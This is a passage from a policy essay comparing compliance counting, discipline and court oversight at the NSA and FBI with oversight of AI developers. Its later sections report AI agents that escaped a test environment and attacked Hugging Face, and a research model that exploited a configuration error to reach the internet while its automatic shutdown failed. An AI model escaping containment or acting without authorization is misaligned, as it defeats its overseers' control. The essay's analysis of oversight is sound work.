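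DeLong was right that a count of incidents means little without some idea of how much work the agency does. But his numerator included only violations that somebody had noticed, while his denominator included every search, whether or not anybody had checked it. If auditors check searches at random, the relationship is roughly:

reported rate = true rate × share of searches checked × share of violations that the checkers recognize

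Suppose that one search in 100 breaks the rules, auditors check one search in 100, and they recognize half of the violations they see. The reported rate will be 0.005 percent, and the true rate will be 200 times higher. DeLong said the NSA recorded searches and passed them to someone else for review, but he did not say how many the reviewers examined. Auditors found 70 of the quarter's 115 improper searches, so the count depended heavily on their work.

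An agency can also find more violations because more people are looking for them. The NSA quadrupled its oversight staff after serious violations in 2009, and recorded infractions rose through 2011 and early 2012. emptywheel argues that unless the NSA automates its checks, it will find only as many improper searches as it has the staff to look for. Analysts may also have become less careful in those years, and the totals don't show how much each explanation contributed to the rise.

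NSD's figures for the FBI are more informative, because NSD divides the violations it finds by the number of searches it reviewed.

Overseers may also receive a different count from the one an agency keeps internally. emptywheel's *The NSA's Funny Numbers, Again* compares the 865 incidents with what the NSA told the Intelligence Oversight Board, a panel that advises the president on unlawful intelligence activities. For the same quarter, the NSA described only 163 violations in depth, though blacked-out passages probably cover more. Part of the gap may be innocent because, according to DeLong, the NSA also records breaches of internal policies that are stricter than the law, so that it can correct confusion early. An agency that does this will record more incidents than one that counts only illegal acts.

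### An 85 percent violation rate

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's April 2017 opinion gives a far higher figure, with about 85 percent of one class of NSA searches breaking the rules. In the same opinion, Judge Collyer criticized the NSA's late reporting.

The figure covers only one kind of search in one search tool. Sections 704 and 705(b) of FISA allow surveillance of particular Americans who are abroad, and the NSA examined every search that used these Americans' identifiers in the tool between 1 November 2015 and 1 May 2016. The tool could search several collections of data at once, including Section 702 data. Some analysts did not realize that they had to exclude collections for which they had not met the search rules, and others did not know how to.

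Many of the improper searches used the same identifier with different dates, so fewer people were affected than the number of searches would imply. The Americans whose identifiers were searched were also already approved targets of surveillance, which probably limited the harm. But the problem had existed since about 2012, and the government could not reliably estimate how many improper searches analysts had run since then. Collyer saw no reason to think that the six months examined were unusually bad.

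An agency-wide average would almost completely hide a failure like this. If analysts had run 1,000 such searches in six months and 850 had broken the rules, those 850 would have added less than a thousandth of a percentage point to a violation rate based on 20 million searches a month. The NSA found the problem by examining one type of search separately.

The same opinion shows that agencies sometimes have a compliance rate only where software produces one. NSA policy requires analysts to read some of a target's messages at set intervals. In the one data store with automatic reminders, analysts met one deadline about 79 percent of the time and the other about 99 percent. The NSA's other stores of Section 702 data had no such system, and neither did the FBI or the CIA.

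### One FBI division

In its March 2025 opinion, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court summarized NSD's reviews of 17 FBI field divisions. Of the 19,364 searches that NSD checked, 171 (0.9 percent) failed the legal standard. Twelve divisions had failure rates of 1 percent or less, and another had no searches to check. But in one division, 46 of 396 searches (11.6 percent) failed. That division accounted for 2 percent of the searches checked and 27 percent of the failures.

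One employee may account for most of the division's failures. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General attributes 43 improper spam searches to a single user, based on reviews in the same period, and no other division in the court's table had more than 25 failures. In September 2024 the court approved an exception for searches meant only to find and mark spam. The same searches would then have been lawful, so the failure rate could have fallen without any change in what staff did.

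An average of 0.9 percent does not show which remedy is needed. It could reflect one confused employee, who needs correcting, or an office whose agents routinely ignore the standard and may need new supervisors.

Trends are similarly hard to read because NSD reviews different offices each time. In four successive opinions, the court reported that 1.8, 4.2, 1.1 and 0.9 percent of searches failed the standard. The rate of errors in labelling searches fell from 5.7 to 2.3 percent and then rose to 7.5 percent. The last figure came from a smaller sample in which one field office made a disproportionate share of the mistakes.

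Random sampling avoids part of this problem. In mid-2024 NSD checked 498 randomly chosen searches that staff had labelled as searches for foreigners and found four violations, so the true rate across the FBI was probably between about 0.2 and 2 percent. But the sample came from 52 offices and averaged fewer than ten searches each, far too few to reveal a single office with a high violation rate.

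### Mislabelled and unlogged searches

When an agent labels a search for an American as a search for a foreigner, the search is left out of the group that NSD reviews in full, and the FBI's software does not prompt the agent for an attorney's approval or a written reason.

NSD found 66 of these mislabelled searches in its partial reviews for the year after April 2024, about 0.6 percent of the searches it checked that were labelled as being for foreigners. One user relying on outdated guidance made 37 of them. Staff also made the opposite mistake about 300 times, but NSD does not count that as a compliance incident because it only gives a foreigner extra protection.

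The 98.6 percent compliance rate leaves out the 66 mislabelled searches. Adding them to both the violations and the total raises the violation rate from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. NSD did not look for mislabelled searches in every office and every month, so the true number is almost certainly higher.

Searches that the FBI never logged, such as those made through its participants filter, are harder to allow for. Suppose that, besides the 9,089 logged U.S. person queries, of which 127 broke the rules, staff ran *k* unlogged ones, all without the required approval. The violation rate becomes:

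(127 + *k*) / (9,089 + *k*)

| Unlogged queries without approval (*k*) | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 2.5% |
| 345 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 11.2% |

A total of 345 unlogged searches is less than one a day across the whole FBI. Nobody knows the real value of *k*, which may be small.

The formula counts breaches of procedure, even when the search itself was justified. Of the 9,089 logged queries, 68, or about 0.75 percent, failed the legal standard. If staff had also run 1,000 unlogged queries, all for good reasons, the share of unjustified searches would fall to 0.67 percent, but the share that broke a rule would rise to 11.2 percent. People who worry mainly about innocent Americans' privacy and people who worry mainly about whether the FBI obeys its approval rules could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same facts.

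Even the number of logged queries depends on whether repeated search terms are counted. The inspector general's 9,089 may include repeats, while the FBI removes them from its published annual figures. Dividing the 127 violations by an annual figure would therefore give a misleading rate. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) also warns that later audits and legal analysis can change figures the government has already published.

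### Adherence figures from AI developers

AI developers publish many percentages about their models, such as how often a model refuses a dangerous request, but very few about whether the company followed its own rules. When Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its scaling policy in 2024, it reported "a small number of instances" in which it had fallen short, according to the text reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. Anthropic admitted to the late evaluations, the weak testing methods, and not explicitly designing its tests in one area to leave the margin for further scaling that its old policy mentioned. It described these failures clearly but did not say how many requirements it had checked, and a few failures out of ten would be much worse than a few out of two hundred.

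The percentage of goals a lab has met would change whenever it replaced one goal with several, even if its work stayed the same. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals in its safety roadmap, one of which was to launch a set of ambitious research projects. It then replaced that goal with several more detailed ones.

A developer that wanted to publish a compliance rate would first have to decide what to count. Public releases are the easiest to count because outsiders can see them, and Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists all Claude models by release date. Internal deployments can be just as dangerous, because employees may give a new model access to the company's code and systems before the public uses it. But usually only the developer knows how many there are. Training runs are harder still to count, because researchers start many small experiments and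 someone has to decide which are large enough to need a review.

A reported compliance rate can vary widely depending on which activities are counted. A company that reviewed all 8 of its public releases but only 10 of its 40 internal deployments could truthfully report a rate of 100 percent for releases, 25 percent for internal deployments, or 38 percent for both together.

Percentages are more useful for safeguards that operate millions of times a day, provided the denominator includes everything the safeguard was supposed to cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. An error rate based on the conversations the filters had screened would have left out all 133 million. A coverage rate would have included them but might still have sounded reassuring. If Anthropic had handled 13.3 billion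 chats in that time, it could have said its filters covered 99 percent of them.

### Eight releases without a mistake

A developer makes too few major decisions for its compliance rate to show outsiders much about how reliable its procedure is. Suppose a company releases eight important models in a year and has a one-in-ten chance of skipping a required review each time. It would still have a 43 percent chance of finishing the year with a perfect record. If it skipped one review, its compliance rate would drop to 87.5 percent.

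The 9,089 FBI queries were numerous and similar enough for NSD to learn from the pattern of errors, and most of them affected few people. But millions of people may use a model within days of its release, so one missed review deserves its own investigation even if the rest of the record looks good.

In a September 2026 dispute, for example, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for "loss of control", the danger that people could no longer direct or stop an AI system. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the complaint concerned the company's Astra models. If the watchdog is right, a compliance rate based on the share of required documents published would count the missing loss-of-control assessment the same as a missing appendix for a minor model. It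 would be more useful to know whether OpenAI had made the assessment without publishing it, and who decided to go ahead with the release.

Outsiders should also be careful about comparing how many failures each company admits. Mowshowitz thought somewhat better of Anthropic after reading its August risk report, because the company had revealed alarming mistakes that it did not have to disclose. He added the condition that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it". A developer that reports five failures may be looking harder than one that reports none, as the NSA may have been after it hired more overseers.

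Outside auditors could soon supply some of the missing numbers. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If the auditors report only a percentage, readers will not know whether it covers every decision or only those the company selected. The labs make so few major decisions each year that the auditors could list them all and mark the ones they checked.

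## Penalties, deadlines and the power to stop a programme

When auditors have confirmed violations, the FBI and the NSA have seldom punished the staff responsible severely, and the FISA court has usually let collection continue while the agencies fixed the problems. Agencies made the biggest concessions when a judge withheld something they needed or when a surveillance law was about to expire.

### Discipline at the FBI

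In 2023 members of Congress wanted to know what consequences, if any, FBI staff faced for improper searches of Section 702 data. The FBI responded that June with its FISA Query Accountability Procedures, which the DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes. DOJ's National Security Division still decides whether a search broke the rules, but the FBI decides whether the employee was at fault. The FBI's national security lawyers investigate, the employee can offer an explanation, and an assistant director decides. Suspected reckless or intentional misconduct goes to the FBI's Inspection Division, which can start formal disciplinary proceedings.

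The penalties for negligence grow with each incident:

| Negligent incidents within 24 months | Consequence |
|---|---|
| First | The employee loses access to FISA data until completing new training and individual counselling with an FBI attorney |
| Second | The employee must also sit in on an NSD review, and an attorney must approve all the employee's searches for between two weeks and a year |
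| Third | The employee loses access while an assistant director decides whether to restore it and whether to refer the case to the Inspection Division |

Between 12 June 2023 and 18 November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 matters under these procedures and found negligence in six. All six employees lost access and had to retrain, and none has had a second negligent incident. The FBI referred one other employee to the Inspection Division to find out whether that person had deliberately skipped approval for searches about members of the media.

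The low number is partly reasonable, because many of the 800 matters involved typing errors. But the FBI also excused staff whose searches had a legitimate purpose but were too weakly linked to a foreign power to meet the legal test. It excused others who did not understand which sensitive searches needed approval. Some of these staff may have been careless about rules the FBI had taught them.

Five of the six negligent employees had not applied the legal standard thoughtfully. Some had run types of searches that the FBI identified in its training as unlikely to meet it. The sixth labelled a search for an American as a search for a foreigner in order to read the results without typing a reason. The FBI classed this as negligence, although it sounds deliberate.

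Staff nevertheless feared the procedures and called the consequences "FISA jail". Some waited months for a decision, partly because the FBI had created a backlog by also applying the procedures to searches run before June 2023. An employee could lose access during the wait, though the FBI sometimes waived this for mistakes such as typing errors. FBI lawyers later set up a faster process for typing errors and tried to reassure staff that they would not be punished for a simple mistake.

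The inspector general's staff thought the procedures had probably improved compliance but could not say by how much. The failure rate had fallen most before the procedures existed, so the threat of penalties can explain only the later part of the improvement.

Since October 2023 the FBI has also included FISA compliance in its annual assessment of the heads of field offices, which can affect their promotions and bonuses. The measure requires them to hold a meeting on compliance at least twice a year. Witnesses found the meetings useful for keeping managers informed, but the inspector general could not determine whether the measure had reduced violations.

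### Twelve cases of deliberate misuse at the NSA

The NSA has published more about staff who broke the rules on purpose. In August 2013, two months after the first Snowden disclosures, Senator Charles Grassley asked the agency's inspector general about intentional misuse of its surveillance powers. In a letter the next month, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) described 12 confirmed cases since the start of 2003. In most of them, employees had used these powers to look up current or former partners.

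| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Civilian resigned or retired before discipline took effect | 7 |
| Civilian received a reprimand, in one case with a ten-day suspension without pay | 2 |
| Member of the military lost rank and pay | 2 |
| Member of the military lost access to the database and to classified information | 1 |

Investigators referred at least six of the cases to the Justice Department. The letter records that the department declined to prosecute one and mentions no charges in the others. For two other cases, the NSA could not tell from its records whether anyone had made a referral.

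The seven who left did give up their jobs, and the NSA had already proposed dismissing two of them. But civilians could avoid formal discipline by leaving first, while all three members of the military received a penalty.

The cases also differ in how long the misuse went unnoticed. Five came to light through polygraph tests or the employees' own admissions, and one of those employees admitted in 2011 to a search he or she had made in 2004. Another employee listened to foreign women's phone calls for about five years, until a woman he was sleeping with told a colleague that she suspected him. Audits of search records uncovered four cases. In one, a service member searched for a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access, and auditors found the searches four days later. The prospect of an audit within days probably deters misuse more than a harsher penalty that may come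 years later or never.

Criminal punishment is rare even in prominent cases. Kevin Clinesmith, the FBI lawyer who altered the CIA's email about Carter Page, received probation.

### Leniency and deterrence

An institution that punishes honest mistakes harshly will hear about fewer of them. Many safety systems therefore treat mistakes and deliberate misconduct differently. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA. The FBI's procedures make a similar distinction. Employees found negligent lose access to FISA data at least until they complete retraining, and repeated negligence brings closer supervision, but formal discipline is meant for reckless or intentional misconduct.

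Leniency is more useful when the overseer has few other ways to learn of a violation. NSD reads the logs of every U.S. person query, so it will usually find an improper one even if the agent doesn't report it. For these queries, the main benefit of leniency is that agents keep running the ones they should. Candour matters more when a violation leaves no log or when only a few engineers understand a system, as with the NSA's alert list. An engineer who expects to be blamed has good reason not to report such a problem, and it may be years before anyone else notices it.

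Discipline has also fallen mostly on junior employees. The FBI's disciplinary procedures cover employees who run improper searches and, since July 2024, those who approve them, but not the officials who chose a default setting that led many agents to search Section 702 data by accident. Sinnar likewise found no consequences for senior officials in any of the five investigations she compared.

Most of the publicly known serious failures at AI developers have involved systems that several people built or configured, such as the gap in Anthropic's chemical and biological filters. Punishing the last engineer to touch such a system would do little to prevent the next failure and would discourage engineers from reporting failures. OpenAI's proposal to judge the leaders of a training run partly on the run's safety case is better, because those leaders can delay the run or assign more people to check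 it.

### How the FISA court has used its power

According to the Congressional Research Service, the law allowed the court, in its annual review of Section 702, either to approve the government's certification and procedures or to order the government to correct them. An order to correct gives an agency time, so collection usually continued while the agency made the corrections. The judges have put pressure on agencies in several ways, under both Section 702 and the earlier phone-records programme.

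| Case | What the court did | Did collection continue? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA phone records, 2009 | Required its approval for each search | Yes | The NSA reviewed its systems and regained normal access after six months |
| Bundled internet messages, 2011 | Ruled the handling rules unlawful and gave the NSA 30 days | Yes | The NSA adopted stricter rules |
| NSA upstream searches, 2016–17 | Delayed renewal and set a deadline | Only in part | The NSA gave up "about" collection |
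| FBI searches, 2018 | Rejected the FBI's procedures | Yes | The FBI began to require reasons, at first from a menu |
| Filter tools, 2026 | Renewed its approval but gave the government a month to appeal or correct problems | Yes | The details are still secret |

Judge Walton's 2009 order put the most direct pressure on an agency, because it made the phone records slow and laborious to use until the NSA had proved that its fixes worked. Stopping collection would have been riskier for a judge, because any records the NSA missed in those months might have been lost for good, and one of them might have mattered. Restricting searches kept the records available for emergencies, so Walton could keep up the pressure for half a year.

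In 2017 Judge Collyer got a larger concession without ordering it. While she delayed renewing Section 702, the government gave up the "about" collection that had made it necessary to ban analysts from searching upstream data for information about Americans. It could instead have tried to show that analysts would obey the ban.

The 2018 ruling had a weaker effect. The government could appeal while the FBI kept searching, and the Bureau responded to the finding that it had violated the Constitution by adding a drop-down menu. When a court rejects written procedures, the agency mainly has to write better ones, whereas in 2009 and 2017 the NSA stood to lose something its analysts used every day.

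Criticism alone has sometimes been enough to prompt reform. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General notes that the FBI adopted some reforms voluntarily after the court found serious problems but ordered no specific remedy. The FBI had to return to the same court every year, which gave it a reason to fix problems before a judge imposed a solution.

Published opinions also leave out some of the court's influence. In October 2013 Walton, then the presiding judge, wrote to senators that about 24 percent of the matters submitted that summer had changed substantially because of the court's questions or actions. Most of those changes never appeared in a public ruling.

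### Expiry dates and the lapse of Section 702

Congress can pressure a programme by giving the law behind it an expiry date, even if it has found no violation. Supporters then need a majority to keep the programme. In April 2024, Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in an act that also required approval for every U.S. person query and a Justice Department review of each one.

Congress instead postponed the next deadline for months in the hope of a compromise, according to *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The foundation treated the deadline as a chance to get Congress to require a warrant before agencies searched for Americans' messages.

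Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a federal housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. After that announcement, Democrats opposed an extension of Section 702, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that members of both parties helped defeat a last attempt at a temporary extension. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026.

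The immediate cause was therefore a dispute over who would control the programme, not a new finding about the FBI's searches. An expiry date gives critics leverage, but they may use it to seek something other than compliance.

The lapse has also had little practical effect so far. According to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026), existing court orders let collection continue until 17 March 2027, and the FISA court can still compel companies to obey them. After that, the government would generally need a court order for each target, as under the original 1978 act.

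A few days before the lapse, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies find other ways to collect the same information. The Congressional Research Service reports that they also wanted the agencies to draft an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary". Expiry would be a much weaker threat if a president could replace a lapsed surveillance law with his own order, as President Bush tried to do with FISA in 2001.

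By 20 November Congress had not restored Section 702. According to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), Republican Senator Mike Rounds wanted to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Democrats had just won both houses in the midterm elections and would take control in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, argued for acting before then, saying a renewal early in 2027 would produce "a very different 702".

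Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who has long opposed warrantless searches, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. Himes and Wyden want different outcomes, but both expect critics to get more from a later renewal. This is good evidence that an expiry date gives critics power, at least when they are gaining seats.

### Laws that can penalize an AI developer

American law does not require AI developers to get permission to train or release models, so they have no permission that could expire. State laws require disclosure and set fines for companies that fail to provide it. The European Union can also remove a model from its market.

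| Law | When it applies | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

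Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as the first state law to do so. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits do not start until 2028, which is a long wait when developers release several major models a year.

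The state fines are small for the companies that will face them. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the financial news site The Paypers, explains that the state's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, New York's fine for a first violation would be 0.01 percent of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be 3 percent, or $300 million. Delaying an important model by a week could easily cost a large developer more than the state fine.

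These laws have force beyond their fines. California's law prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their own safety frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This is close to the FISA court's rule against false statements. A company that breaks its own framework now has to disclose this, stay silent, or risk breaking the law, and its in-house lawyers can use that risk to argue for caution.

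The European Commission's powers are closest to a court's. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. But it cannot stop an American company from training the model in the United States or giving it to its own staff, and a model can do harm during training or internal use.

There is little enforcement to judge so far, since only California's law and the EU's have taken effect. The most prominent test of California's law is the Midas Project's September complaint about OpenAI's Astra models. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty under the law, so the group cannot bring a case itself. OpenAI also faces a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face breach, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

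The FISA court's experience suggests that the first penalties will be modest and concern missing or late documents. A regulator can easily prove that a report is missing, but to show that a published risk assessment is wrong, it needs access to the company's evidence and enough expertise to challenge it.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in 2026 without being ordered to. One of these pauses, in August, had two causes. In July, a group of the company's AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face's computer systems. Tests then suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks.

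On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A rule the company had written earlier seems to have contributed to the delay, though the breach would have been a strong reason to slow down anyway.

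According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It stopped some other research immediately after the breach and restarted each project only after checking its security. OpenAI says the new security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The statement describes the two-week pause in the past tense, so the public may have learned of it only after it had ended.

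OpenAI began releasing Astra a few weeks later, in early September. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged its own safeguards good enough to go ahead.

The second pause followed a failure of the controls that OpenAI had been strengthening. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

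In August OpenAI had said that for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. If that rule covered this alert, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours. Intelligence agencies have also had trouble following written rules. NSA analysts searched upstream data for information about Americans for years after the FISA court had prohibited it.

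In response, OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and any use with tools of its most capable models. It also decided to abandon the run involving the model that had got online and start again with better alignment training. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because its greater persistence came with a risk of unauthorized actions.

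OpenAI later said the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and says a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That would be a large improvement on two and a half hours, if the system works in an emergency.

These pauses are evidence that a company can stop itself. OpenAI acted within days, while the FISA court let the NSA collect bundled messages for five months before ruling on them. OpenAI also gave up training time while its competitors could continue.

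Both pauses, however, came after a model had escaped its restrictions, and OpenAI alone decided when its repairs were good enough. In 2009 the NSA had to convince a judge that its repairs were sufficient. A company in OpenAI's position has a financial incentive to believe that its repairs have worked, because each further week of delay costs it money. The September escape suggests that the August repairs were incomplete, though the model may have exploited a weakness that nobody could reasonably have found in two weeks.

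Competition also limits how long any company will pause alone. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in early September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but that agreement could be difficult. OpenAI was so short of computing power at the time that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position loses somewhat less by pausing training, because it can use some of the same chips to serve customers.

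A joint pause would also carry legal risks. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported.

### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would bind all the leading developers at once. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and it would let the government block a training run it considered too risky. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

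Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had supported his earlier call for a slowdown. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Critics who use this term in AI debates usually mean that large companies are asking for rules that would burden smaller competitors.

The charge has some basis. Anthropic can afford resident evaluators and long risk assessments more easily than a new company can, and it would have more influence over how officials interpreted the law. A revenue threshold like New York's would exempt small companies, but it would not help one growing fast enough to challenge the leaders.

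The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would first delay whichever company had the strongest model, and that is often Anthropic. But the rule could also protect a leader by slowing a rival that was about to overtake it, so its effect on competition would depend on which company was ahead when the rule came into force.

Officials could also use a power to block training against a company that the president disliked. The dismissal of 17 inspectors general in January 2025 suggests that legal limits may not prevent this. Requiring a court to approve each order would reduce the risk but might delay the power's use in an emergency.

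Officials might also hesitate to use the power to stop a programme. FISA judges rarely stopped collection outright because a mistake could have very serious consequences, and a regulator deciding whether to halt a training run worth billions of dollars would feel similar pressure. The regulator would probably act more often if it had a milder option, such as letting a company finish training a model but barring staff from using it until outside testers confirmed that the safeguards worked. Walton's order on phone records did much the same. The waiting period would also have the advantage of applying automatically, so nobody would first have to prove that a company had done something wrong.

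## How far the comparison between spy agencies and AI developers holds

Using the FBI and the NSA to predict how AI developers will behave is an argument from analogy, which assumes that similar checks under similar pressures should fail in similar ways. The argument works only if the agencies and the developers face similar checks and pressures, and if those caused the agencies' failures. If the failures came from something peculiar to spying, we could learn little from them about a company that builds AI models.

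Oversight of spy agencies and AI developers is similar mainly in its internal checks. FBI attorneys approve their colleagues' searches much as OpenAI's safety staff review their colleagues' models, and both institutions rely on employees to report mistakes. But the FBI also answers to a court and to Congress, and AI developers have no close equivalent.

The pressures are similar too. An agent fears missing an attack, and a chief executive fears losing to a less careful competitor. In both cases, the person who might refuse can see what would be lost by refusing, while the harm a refusal might prevent is uncertain and would mostly fall on strangers. One difference is that many people at AI developers own shares in the company whose models they review, whereas FBI agents don't earn more by searching more.

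It is harder to test whether these checks and pressures caused the failures, but similar failures occur outside intelligence work. In *Navigating AI Compliance*, Tkeshelashvili and Saade (2024) studied eleven cases from other industries, including the collapse of Lehman Brothers and the blood-testing fraud at Theranos. They blamed leaders who never committed to compliance, training that did not match the written policy, and employees or machines that failed to follow a procedure. The FBI also had bad training and simple errors. But the study included only cases where something had gone wrong, so it cannot show how often institutions with similar checks avoid such failures.

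### Why developers might do worse

The FBI could not change its search procedures without a judge's approval, but no outsider could have blocked any version of Anthropic's scaling policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ninth version of the policy, which first took effect in September 2023. After the company dropped its pledge to pause, an executive told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

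The FBI faces no such competitive pressure. If it stops searching for a month, no rival bureau takes over its cases. Competition is also a convenient excuse, so executives' complaints about it are weak evidence of how much it affects them, although Anthropic did give up the commitment.

Reviews of AI models also go out of date faster than reviews of surveillance procedures. The FISA court could examine the FBI's procedures once a year because the way agents search a database of messages changes little in that time. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that a Massachusetts Senate proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. The proposal's supporters presumably think a yearly audit, which Illinois has chosen, is too infrequent.

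State laws require developers to report some incidents, but no court routinely reads their safety reports and decides whether the work may continue. A developer that misreads its own policy may therefore go uncorrected for longer than the NSA did.

The policies are also thin. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them against practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18 percent, and combining the best score that any company achieved on each criterion would give only 54 percent. The scores measure what the policies promise, not whether companies keep those promises, and some companies have since rewritten their policies. But the low scores suggest that a developer could do something dangerous that its policy does not mention. That kind of failure was less common at the FBI, where most violations broke a written rule.

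### Staff who can leave or speak out

An NSA employee who gives classified documents to a journalist risks years in prison. Edward Snowden fled abroad, and prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. An AI researcher who criticizes an employer mainly risks losing a job or money, or being sued.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Press coverage of his refusal led OpenAI to back down, with little help from the law.

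Employees of AI companies can campaign together in public, which intelligence officers could hardly do about a classified programme. Such collective protest has grown quickly. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. By October, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted more influence over safety, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026).

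But signing a letter about national policy is safer than objecting to your employer's next product. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part in the firing. She denies discriminating against anyone. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that this uncertainty is itself a warning to everyone still at the company.

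In October, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argued that further firings at OpenAI exposed the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and co-wrote the August article, so the two pieces are not independent evidence of a pattern.

Legal protection for whistleblowers at AI developers is improving but incomplete. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many AI risks were not yet illegal, according to the 2024 letter. California's AI safety law partly fixes this by protecting some employees who report a catastrophic danger. Late amendments narrowed the group it covers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final text protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. At the NSA, the people who knew what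 was on the alert list were engineers and analysts, and their counterparts at an AI developer might not qualify. They could still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they reported a breach of the law.

Staff pressure does not always favour caution. When OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Many held shares they would soon have a chance to sell. Dismissing the chief executive is the strongest power an internal overseer can have, but the staff helped to reverse the decision within five days.

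### Small companies and willing leaders

OpenAI and Anthropic are much smaller than the FBI, which has more than 35,000 employees, so it is easier to find the person there who knows the answer. Mira Murati could check Altman's account of the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo by asking OpenAI's top lawyer. But OpenAI was even smaller when its directors learned only by chance of the unapproved GPT-4 test in India. The advantage of being small will also shrink as the companies grow.

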